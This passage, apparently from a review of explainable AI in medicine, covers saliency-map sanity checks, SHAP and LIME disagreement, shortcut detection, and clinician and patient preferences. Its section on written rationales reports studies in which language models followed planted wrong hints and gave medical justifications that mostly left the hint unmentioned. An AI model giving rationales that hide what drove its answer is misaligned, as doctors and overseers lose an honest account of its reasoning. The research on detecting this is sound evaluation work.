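American law gives weight to reasons that a professional can review, so it matters whether the reasons on the screen are the ones that drove the output. Researchers can test this without doctors or patients. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a complicated model's answer, so researchers can't check a heat map against it directly. Instead, they make a change whose effect they can predict, by damaging the model, hiding part of the input or planting a false clue, and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

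### Scrambling the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If someone replaces them with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, and a heat map that explained its answers ought to look quite different. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Take a trained network and an image, and compute the heat map.
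2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer, and continue until every weight is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by checking whether the pixels still rank in the same order of importance.

The basic map, which records how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed when the weights were randomized, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation hardly changed. It works backwards from the output and discards negative signals on the way, which gives crisp pictures, and they stayed crisp even when the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a photograph without a trained model. Integrated gradients was harder to judge. The shape of a bird remained visible after much of the network was randomized,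 but the pixels that had counted for and against "bird" were now jumbled, which someone looking at the map would probably not have noticed.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. A large network can memorise shuffled labels, but its predictions on new images will be no better than chance. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations are the same as those from a network trained on the correct diagnoses, they don't depend on the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

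Whether a method passes depends partly on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. The test can detect a map that ignores the model, but passing is weak evidence that a map describes the model correctly. A program that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass, because the speckle would change with the weights.

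Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Of eight methods, five failed on a model that detects pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and two failed on a model that detects pneumonia. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both models, though guided backpropagation may have passed because the passing criterion was different. Chest X-rays all look rather alike, and a map passed if it resembled the original map no more than the maps of two different patients resemble each other.

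### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also checked whether the maps marked the disease. They scored each map from 0 to 1 by how well its highlighted pixels matched the region experts had marked. For comparison, they scored a network trained to locate the disease and a single average region used for every patient.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map | 0.024 | 0.160 |
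| Same average region for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, only one of the eight methods, XRAI, located the disease better than the average region, which does not depend on the patient's image. XRAI was also the best at locating pneumothorax, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets, which means it did not respond enough to what the model had learned.

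The maps also changed when the network was retrained. Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network twice on the pneumothorax images and compared the two sets of maps. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method used to produce the maps. The outputs of two separately trained localisation networks had a similarity of 0.98.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists at locating ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined the findings as a reference. A separate group of three outlined them again and marked the most representative point of each, and the study scored both this group and the heat maps against the reference outlines. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the outlines was on average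 26.6% worse than the radiologists', and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point they marked. It did worst on lung lesions and had more trouble with findings that were small, irregular or present in several places. On two findings, though, it overlapped with the outlines better than the second group of radiologists did.

Saliency maps from more recent models still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used some of the same Stanford images. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network, the older kind of image model, and for 38.1% with a transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

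These results are a good reason not to use a heat map to find a lesion. They are weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe the model, because the radiologists' outlines show where the disease is, not what the model used. If a model recognised a pneumothorax by the chest tube that doctors had already inserted to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the tube, and the test would count that as a miss. Saporta and colleagues' model detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well (0.969, where 0.5 is chance), but the hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. They admit that it is hard to tell whether such mismatches come from the model or the map.

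Other tests don't need a radiologist. One gradually reveals an image, starting with the regions that the saliency map ranks highest, and records how quickly the model's prediction recovers. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on a test of this kind with chest X-rays, below the 0.683 for randomly selected regions. Grad-CAM did better than random selection on a second metric and in the researchers' own inspection, so they advise caution with the first metric.

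*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compared the faithfulness of six explanation methods on patient records collected over time. SHAP always beat a random ranking but did worse than methods that use the model's internal gradients. It was also slow, needing an estimated 300 hours to explain 137,778 predictions of death. SHAP is therefore popular partly because it works with any model, including one whose internals the user can't access.

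### When two methods give different reasons

Two explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Suppose a model predicts the risk of sepsis. It starts at 10% and adds 20 percentage points if the patient has high lactate, a fast heart rate, or both. It adds 4 points for age over 75, 3 for diabetes and 2 for recent surgery. A patient with all five has a predicted risk of 39%.

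SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the points each one contributes. Either a high lactate or a fast heart rate is enough to add the 20 points, so whichever comes first gets all 20 and the other gets none, and each averages 10. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes another common method, LIME, which creates altered copies of the patient, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real patient. Suppose the closest copies each differ from her in only one input. Removing either the high lactate or the fast heart rate doesn't change the prediction, because the other still adds the 20 points, so LIME gives both a zero.

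| Input | SHAP | LIME, close copies only |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate | +10 | 0 |
| Fast heart rate | +10 | 0 |
| Age over 75 | +4 | +4 |
| Diabetes | +3 | +3 |
| Recent surgery | +2 | +2 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, propose several measures of disagreement. The simplest takes the top few inputs from each explanation:

feature agreement = inputs that appear in both top-k lists / k

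SHAP's top three features here are lactate, heart rate and age, while LIME's are age, diabetes and surgery. They share only age, so the agreement is 1/3. LIME's numbers would match SHAP's if its settings gave equal weight to copies with neither high lactate nor a fast heart rate.

Both charts describe the model accurately. SHAP divides credit for the prediction among the inputs, while this version of LIME shows how the prediction would change if one input were different. But a doctor who saw only the LIME chart would think that lactate and heart rate had not contributed to a sepsis warning.

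Explanation methods also disagree when applied to real clinical models. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and a method that shuffles one input at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest correlation between any two methods' rankings was 0.11. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the shuffling method measures lost accuracy across many patients, while SHAP and LIME estimate each input's contribution to one patient's score.

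An explanation can also change when the developer records the same data differently. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sorted numerical inputs into bands and found cases in which the explanation changed substantially but the prediction barely did. With three bands, SHAP explanations typically shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking but not at the top. With five or more bands, LIME explanations shifted no more than they did between two runs on the same case.

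Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, these specialists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A hospital that buys finished software will usually see only the method the vendor chose.

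### Looking for shortcuts

Explanations have a better record with developers and auditors looking for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. Early COVID-19 models were an obvious place to look. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays from COVID-19 patients and 1,069 from patients whose pneumonia predated the pandemic. A model may be able to separate two groups of images from different times and sources by the equipment or the labelling on the film.

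Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee showed that models of this kind took shortcuts, using heat maps and generative networks, which redraw an image so that the classifier changes its answer. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* reports that the models classified most images based on areas outside the lungs, which a radiologist could recognize as a problem without knowing anything about machine learning.

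Shortcuts are harder to detect in images of skin lesions, because they may lie in the same place as the disease. DeGrave and other colleagues later audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They generated pairs of nearly identical images that the classifiers labelled differently, and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. The classifiers responded to patterns of pigment in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A heat map could hardly have revealed the use of colour balance, which is a property of the whole picture.

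Developers can sometimes fix the problems they find. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports that a chest X-ray model trained with one label per image relied on unintended patterns. Training with more detailed annotations shifted the model's attention to more appropriate regions and improved its diagnoses, especially on images from other sources.

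The successes all involve a shortcut that somebody noticed, so they don't show how many other shortcuts the explanations missed. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues deliberately built shortcuts into models and tested whether feature attribution and two other kinds of explanation could reveal them to a user who didn't know what to look for. The methods did poorly, especially when the shortcut was something like a slight blur in the background. Feature attribution also sometimes suggested a shortcut in models that had none.

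A heat map is a reasonable basis for suspecting that a model relies on a particular cue. An auditor can confirm this by altering the cue and seeing whether the model's answer changes, or by testing the model at another hospital. Both methods require time and a set of images, which a doctor reading one patient's scan doesn't have.

### Testing a written rationale

A language model's rationale is text, so researchers can test whether it mentions what influenced the answer. The simplest way is to add a hint to the question. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions from a medical exam to three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They then asked the questions again with a wrong hint added, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". The models chose the hinted answer in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy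 fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

The rationales are more worrying than the models' acceptance of a blunt hint, which is not very surprising in models trained to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Gemini gave medical reasons for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's rationales mentioned it about half the time, though Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others. If a doctor included her own mistaken suspicion in a question, the model could repeat it with a medical argument and no indication that it came from her.

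Another test removes the evidence cited in a model's explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a sign of DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts in support. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the jaw and palate findings from the question, but changed when they removed the heart defect. Across six models and 150 questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on the individual steps of a rationale and found that the answer changed about 10% of the time.

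These figures probably make the rationales look worse than they are. In the invented sepsis model, removing lactate changed nothing because the heart rate was enough by itself. If a patient has three findings that each point to the same diagnosis, a doctor would rightly keep that diagnosis without one of them. This could also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). They interpret the difference as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts, but easy questions may contain more clues than the model needs.

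Bolla and colleagues also reworded the questions while trying to keep the content the same. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. Some concepts may therefore have seemed to matter only because the answers were unstable.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this difficulty by also reading the rationale. They changed a clinical detail in exam questions, for instance by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding or swapping the patient's sex, and checked whether the rationale mentioned the new detail and whether the answer changed. In one case they replaced "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic", but the rationale still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug.

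When Xu and colleagues altered the questions, in 72.9% of cases neither the rationale nor the answer reflected the change, across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. A rationale may also leave out a detail that doesn't matter, but one that discusses acute illness when the question says chronic clearly misdescribes the patient. Xu and colleagues also damaged the rationales and let the models continue from there, which typically made no difference to accuracy.

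Many of these models are small, and all are older than the best now available. The hint test is the most convincing of the three because the researchers knew exactly what had changed the answer. Removing or altering a detail is less informative when the case contains other evidence for the same conclusion.

### Checking cited sources

Anyone can check whether a cited source supports a statement, but checking thousands of citations by hand is slow. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues therefore built a program, SourceCheckup (*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, 2025). It splits a model's answer into separate statements, downloads the cited pages, and has a language model judge whether any of them supports each statement. Its judgments agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

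The test covered seven models and 800 medical questions, with about 58,000 pairs of statement and source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even with GPT-4o using web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. An unsupported statement may still be true, because the model may have learned it in training and cited a page about something else, but a reader who clicks the link will not find the evidence there.

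Such a check does not test faithfulness, because a model can produce an answer first and then find a reputable guideline that supports it. Fok and Weld would argue that the check may be enough for a doctor who only wants to know whether the claim is true. But she still has to open the guideline, and she won't learn from it which other guidelines the model did not use.

### Why a faithful explanation may not help the user

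Grad-CAM has one of the better records in technical tests of heat maps. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether it could give doctors the warning they would want when a model is wrong. They trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities the models reported were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

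Both models passed the randomisation test. For the convolutional network, the researchers also proved that the map is exact. Before the software hides the negative values, the numbers in the map add up to the model's score for the disease, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the map shows which parts of the input contributed to that score.

They then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, as a rough measure of whether the map looked sensible. At the first hospital, this separated correct findings from false alarms no better than chance for the convolutional network (0.484, where 0.5 is chance) and barely better for the transformer (0.524). The model's own confidence separated them better, but still not very well (0.646 and 0.660). In Hanoi, the convolutional network's false alarm rate was 57%. Keeping only the more confident half of its findings cut the rate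 to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50%. A detector that combined the maps with confidence and was tuned at the first hospital did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone, because the relation between map concentration and correct answers had reversed.

The maps were faithful to the model, but they failed to distinguish confident false alarms from correct detections. A model gives a confident false alarm when it finds strong evidence for a disease that isn't there. That evidence usually lies in the chest, where real disease would be, so a faithful map of a false alarm looks much like a faithful map of a correct detection.

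Chapagai and colleagues summarised each map in a single number and did not test any readers. A radiologist might notice something in the shape or position of a warm patch that the number misses, and might also find a false alarm more believable after seeing the patch. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing explanations with a reference dataset cannot settle their value, because that depends on the user and the setting as well as the model. In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, ten clinicians saw explanations from the same model for the same images. Some estimated more accurately with the explanations and others less accurately, so no single faithfulness score for that model could have predicted both results.

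## What clinicians and patients say they need

If an explanation helps one clinician and misleads another, as in the ultrasound study, a developer needs to know who will use it. Researchers have asked people what they want from health AI through interviews, questionnaires, citizens' juries and choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between invented products. Most want a clinician to stay in charge. They disagree much more about whether an explanation is worth some loss of accuracy, and their answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

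### What clinicians asked for first

Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine for *What Clinicians Want* (2019). The clinicians accepted that a model would sometimes be wrong, but they wanted to know when it was likely to fail, how its developers had validated it and how certain it was about a particular patient. They also wanted to see which facts about the patient had led to the prediction, so that they could compare them with their own reasoning, especially when they disagreed with the model. An explanation would help them justify a decision to colleagues and patients.

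The same year, Carrie Cai and colleagues published *"Hello AI"*, based on interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they tried a system for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists asked about the system much as they would about a colleague giving a second opinion. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) summarises their requests as covering more than accuracy, including the system's training data and how conservative or liberal its decisions were. A pathologist who knows that a colleague is quick to diagnose cancer can allow for it, and could do the same with software.

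Most of these requests are about the system as a whole, so a leaflet or a training session could meet them. Only the request for the reasons behind a particular patient's result requires something like SHAP.

More recent interviews suggest that developers and clinicians still prioritise different information about AI. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it in their normal work. Some clinicians learned about a system by experimenting with it.

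The Dutch clinicians largely left it to institutions to establish whether a system deserved trust, but they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an uncertain or wrong output. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, observe that physicians are legally responsible for what happens to their patients and feel that responsibility. A doctor may therefore want reasons to record in the patient's file, even if they don't improve her decision.

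### How intensive-care staff read an alert

Few people interviewed in early studies could react to the kind of explanation a hospital might install. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed a working prototype to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and interviewed each for 45 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the 14 had used computerised decision support, none of it driven by AI, and the other three still worked with paper charts.

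The prototype gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient's vital signs will set off the hospital's early-warning score. Participants saw two patients. For each, the screen listed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm first, but the other method didn't list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the triggering vital sign but ranked it differently.

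Krishna and colleagues had found that data scientists mostly had no principled way to handle conflicting explanations, but the clinicians didn't think they needed one. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation would prompt them to review the patient and would be one consideration among many, so a different list of factors might well still lead them to review the patient. A senior doctor pointed out that in medicine, different evidence often supports the same conclusion. Six participants cared more about accurate predictions than accurate explanations, including a senior nurse who would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

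This tolerance may not extend to false alarms. Rahman and colleagues chose cases in which the prediction was correct, so participants could ignore a poor explanation without consequence. If the prediction is wrong, an odd factor on the screen may be the only visible sign of the error, and a clinician who has learned to overlook odd factors could miss it. The researchers call for studies in which the tool's prediction conflicts with what clinicians expect.

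The clinicians also judged explanations largely by whether they agreed with them. Twelve said that alignment with their own thinking fostered trust. One senior doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth", and another would reconsider a case if the tool gave a plausible reason. People judge colleagues in much the same way, but agreement shows only that an explanation is plausible, not that it reflects how the model reached its answer. If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation should look strange, so a method that always produced familiar factors would please these clinicians while hiding the shortcut.

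Ten participants wanted information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate over several hours. The prototype sometimes listed length of stay as a factor, but a senior nurse said everyone already knows that long-stay patients are at greater risk. Nine wanted the tool to take account of the patient's history and other illnesses, seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was and whether it might be biased. A junior doctor was concerned that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust printed data over someone's intuition.

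Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians are first deciding whether to trust a tool, and less once they know from experience how well it performs. They also expect junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff do. Eleven participants said that repeated use, consistent performance and seeing how patients fared would shape their trust. This makes sense, since a nurse who has followed up two hundred alerts has better evidence about the tool than an explanation listing three factors could give her. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, and none of them had used this kind of AI tool at work, so the conclusion rests on what clinicians expect of themselves and on an existing theory of how trust develops.

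Experienced users may still open an explanation when a prediction surprises them. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said they would click to see the reasons if the AI rated a patient as high-risk and they disagreed, but probably wouldn't if they agreed. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a literature review, cites two studies in which explanations became more important when the AI's answer might differ from the clinician's.

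A clinician who behaves this way will look at explanations mainly in the kind of case that RAIR and RSR count. If she and the AI make the same error, she won't open the explanation, so it can't help her.

### Which format they prefer

When researchers show clinicians several kinds of explanation, SHAP charts tend to do well. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to assess ten real COVID-19 cases each. A model predicted whether the patient needed to be in hospital, and the clinicians rated how understandable and how actionable three explanations were:

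- a Bayesian network, a readable model that people can draw as a diagram of linked factors;
- a SHAP chart;
- AraucanaXAI, which fits a small decision tree to cases resembling the patient and shows the rules that lead to the prediction.

In a study by Bergomi and colleagues, clinicians preferred SHAP for its simplicity, though opinions varied with specialty and experience. The researchers also consider another explanation method, AraucanaXAI, promising. The clinicians agreed with the predictions 86% of the time on average, which the researchers treat as a warning sign of automation bias. Agreement alone can't establish that bias, because clinicians should usually agree with a model that is usually right.

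In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, healthcare professionals who treat heart disease also strongly supported SHAP, although one admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Most found the chart intuitive after a short explanation and liked that its bars and colours made it quick to read. One clinician approved of it because it gave most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, which "matches what I would have guessed".

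Some of these professionals wanted the chart to show normal ranges. With a normal range, a doctor can see whether a blood value is itself abnormal, which a SHAP bar does not show. The request suggests they wanted to use the chart to assess the patient as well as to understand the model. Adding normal ranges would be easy and give them something they could check.

Clinicians may welcome almost any clear format. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and rules for a model that predicts deterioration. Clinicians understood all three, and each increased their trust in the model and their understanding of it. If every format increases trust, trust ratings won't help designers much in choosing between them.

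Comparisons of explanations are more useful when users are asked about errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about software that judges how far a cancer has spread. The explanation closest to clinical reasoning earned the most trust but took more effort to read. A simpler display was not enough to explain the cancer's stage, but it let users verify individual lesions. Their confidence rose when the display agreed with what they saw on the scan and fell when it exposed an AI error. An explanation that lowers trust by exposing an error is useful, but it would score poorly on a questionnaire that treats more trust as better.

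### What makes health workers trust a system

Tun, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, reviewed 27 studies published between 2020 and 2024, most of them qualitative. They found eight themes:

- transparency,
- training and familiarity,
- usability,
- reliability,
- validation in different clinical settings,
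- ethics and legal liability,
- design centred on people,
- control over the tool.

They recommend explainable models, training, and user involvement. A list of themes shows what health workers brought up, but not how much of one they would give up for another.

Other reviews disagree somewhat about how explanations affect trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* discusses ten studies on the subject, many of which reported that physicians trusted a system more if it gave explanations. Doctors who tried a psychiatric system felt comfortable with it partly because its recommendations "never surprised" them, but a system that never surprises doctors can't correct them very often. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, in which clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations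 could raise trust, but confusing or demanding ones had no effect or lowered it.

Health professionals asked to rank what matters to them tend to put explanations in the middle of the list. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six professionals and surveyed 41 for *Towards HCXAI*. The participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether they trusted a system. They still consistently asked for explanations, which suggests they wanted them for something other than deciding whether to trust it.

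A vignette study in Spain produced nearly the opposite order. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI* (Ríos-Díaz, 2026), 275 health professionals rated 16 scenarios that differed in eight respects. Explainability had an estimated effect of 0.63 on the ratings, about the same as agreement within the clinical team (0.64) and a little less than a familiar interface (0.71). The system's stated accuracy had an effect of only 0.10.

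Perhaps professionals think they should put validation first but respond more to other things when they read about a concrete case. Ríos-Díaz similarly interprets the result as a sign that clinicians judge AI partly by the social cues they would use for a person. But the effect of accuracy also depends on how far apart the high and low figures in the scenarios were. A doctor would rightly pay little attention to a difference between 90% and 92%, and a lot to one between 60% and 92%. If the result holds for real systems, it is worrying, because a vendor could gain clinicians' trust with a familiar screen and a neat chart without improving the model.

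### Accuracy or an explanation

The same problem is easier to see in studies of the public. Three of these studies asked people to weigh accuracy against explanations and got different answers.

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues organised two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom and described them in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each jury's 18 members heard and discussed evidence for five days before voting. They chose between a system that was 75% accurate and explained its decisions fully, one that was 85% accurate and explained them partly, and one that was 95% accurate and gave no explanation. The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for screening job applicants and for a decision in criminal justice.

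The jurors valued accuracy in medical decisions because an inaccurate decision could do serious harm, and a more accurate system could also make services more efficient. They valued explanations because these would help people learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and would make bias easier to find and correct. A rejected job applicant can use the reasons to prepare a better application, while a stroke patient needs the right treatment within hours and has little use for the reasons until later.

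*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Thomas Ploug and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 1,027 adults in Denmark chose repeatedly between hospital AI systems with different features. Whether a physician had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the total weight in their choices, the level of explanation for 27.3%, and testing for discrimination for 14.8%. The other features, including accuracy, together accounted for the remaining 11%.

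Refractor's *AI in Health* reports that in a survey of 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries, 70.2% wanted AI that let users see how it reached its conclusions, even if this made it less accurate. Most patients (72.9%) wanted the software to assist and a clinician to make the final decision. Only 4.4% supported diagnosis by AI alone, and 6.6% preferred diagnosis by a physician without any AI.

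These results conflict less than they seem to. A choice experiment calculates the weight of a feature from the difference between its best and worst versions, so the weight depends on the range that the researchers offer. Take an invented patient who values each percentage point of accuracy at 1 unit and a full explanation at 10:

| Largest difference in accuracy on offer | Value of that difference | Value of the explanation | Weight of the explanation |
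|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 20 points | 20 | 10 | 33% |

The same person, with the same preferences, could choose an explained system over an unexplained one that is 5 points more accurate, but choose the unexplained one if it is 20 points more accurate. The British jurors faced a gap of 20 points between the fully explained system and the unexplained one, which is large when it means 20 more correct diagnoses in every 100 patients. The survey question didn't say how much accuracy would be lost, so respondents could have imagined a trivial loss.

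The jurors also had five days to think and could question experts, while survey respondents answered on the spot. A developer who wants to know whether patients would accept a less accurate but readable model therefore has to tell them how much less accurate it is. Rudin argues that for many tables of patient data, a readable model may be hardly any less accurate, in which case patients wouldn't have to choose between accuracy and readability.

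### Labels for patients

A patient could also receive information about the system as a whole, perhaps on a short label like the one on a medicine packet. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, tested what such a label should contain. The 340 participants were volunteers from a US research registry who had seen a primary care or heart doctor in the past three years. They imagined that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots.

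Each participant saw 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight items that earlier research with patients and clinicians had identified as important for trust. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which a change raised the chance that participants would pick the device.

| Change to the label | Trust | Use |
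|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Gives high instead of low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Mentions that a clinician verifies results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| States the benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing is opt-in instead of opt-out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Mentions endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| Validation is external instead of internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
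| Safety checks are proactive instead of reactive | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Regulatory approval raised trust the most, but a clinician's involvement had the largest effect on willingness to use the device. It raised willingness by 25.3 points among people who knew little about AI, compared with 9.6 points among those who were very or extremely familiar with it. Among people aged 55 or over, the increase was 30.1 points.

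Patients may have given little weight to some items because the label did not make their importance clear. External validation means that the developers tested the device on people from outside the original setting. It hardly affected patients' choices, although the Mount Sinai X-ray model shows how much it can matter. Accuracy figures raised willingness to use the device by 21.4 points among people with high health literacy, but by only 7.7 points among others. Both versions of the label described some form of safety checking, so the result for that item doesn't mean that patients are indifferent to safety.

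In a second experiment, participants rated four labels one at a time. In about 84% of ratings, they found the label easy to understand. In 71% they said they would trust the device's results, and in 63% they said they would seek a second opinion. Patients may trust an alert enough to act on it and still want a doctor to confirm what it means.

The sample was unusually well educated (78% had at least a bachelor's degree), so a label that suited these participants may be too hard for many patients to understand. None of the eight items explains why the app raised a particular alert, so Zhu shows which facts about a device influence patients, but not whether they would give up any of those facts for an explanation of their own result.

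The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a British choice experiment with more than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public. They chose between skin cancer detection technologies that differed in accuracy, cost, place of use, whether clinical guidelines recommended them, and the range of skin tones in the data behind them. All of these influenced people's choices, but accuracy mattered by far the most, especially the risk of missing a cancer. GPs cared about missed cancers even more than patients did.

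Explanations were not among the characteristics that the university lists, so the study can't show that people prefer accuracy to explanations. It does show that overall accuracy doesn't capture what patients care about. A system that misses few cancers but sends many healthy people for tests could have the same overall accuracy as one that misses more cancers but sends fewer healthy people for tests, and most of these participants would not consider them equally good. Asking people to weigh explanations against a single accuracy figure leaves out the difference between these errors.

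Participants also preferred tools that a professional uses in the surgery to ones that patients use alone at home. A Gallup poll from November 2026 also found a wish for human involvement. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that patients are more open to AI decisions about their care than providers assume, as long as a person oversees those decisions. Many patients who want an explanation may be thinking of a doctor who can answer their questions.

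### Causes and counterfactuals

Doctors and patients may also want different things from an explanation of a single diagnosis. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a November 2026 news report, describes a study that presented clinical scenarios to doctors and to patient proxies (people standing in for patients). Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, such as how a disease produces the symptoms. The proxies were significantly more satisfied than the doctors with counterfactual explanations.

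Patients might like counterfactual explanations, such as "If your blood pressure had been normal, your risk would have been low", because they are short, need no chart and seem to suggest what to do. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested similar explanations for credit scores. Physicians already know many ways a case could have been different, and may be more interested in whether the mechanism makes sense.

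Current systems can't easily satisfy either preference. SHAP charts and heat maps don't provide the causal account that both groups wanted, and a causal account written by a language model may not be faithful to how the system reached its output. Counterfactuals could mislead patients in particular. Like a SHAP value, the sentence about blood pressure describes only the model, but a patient could easily take it as a promise that lowering her blood pressure will lower her risk by the same amount.

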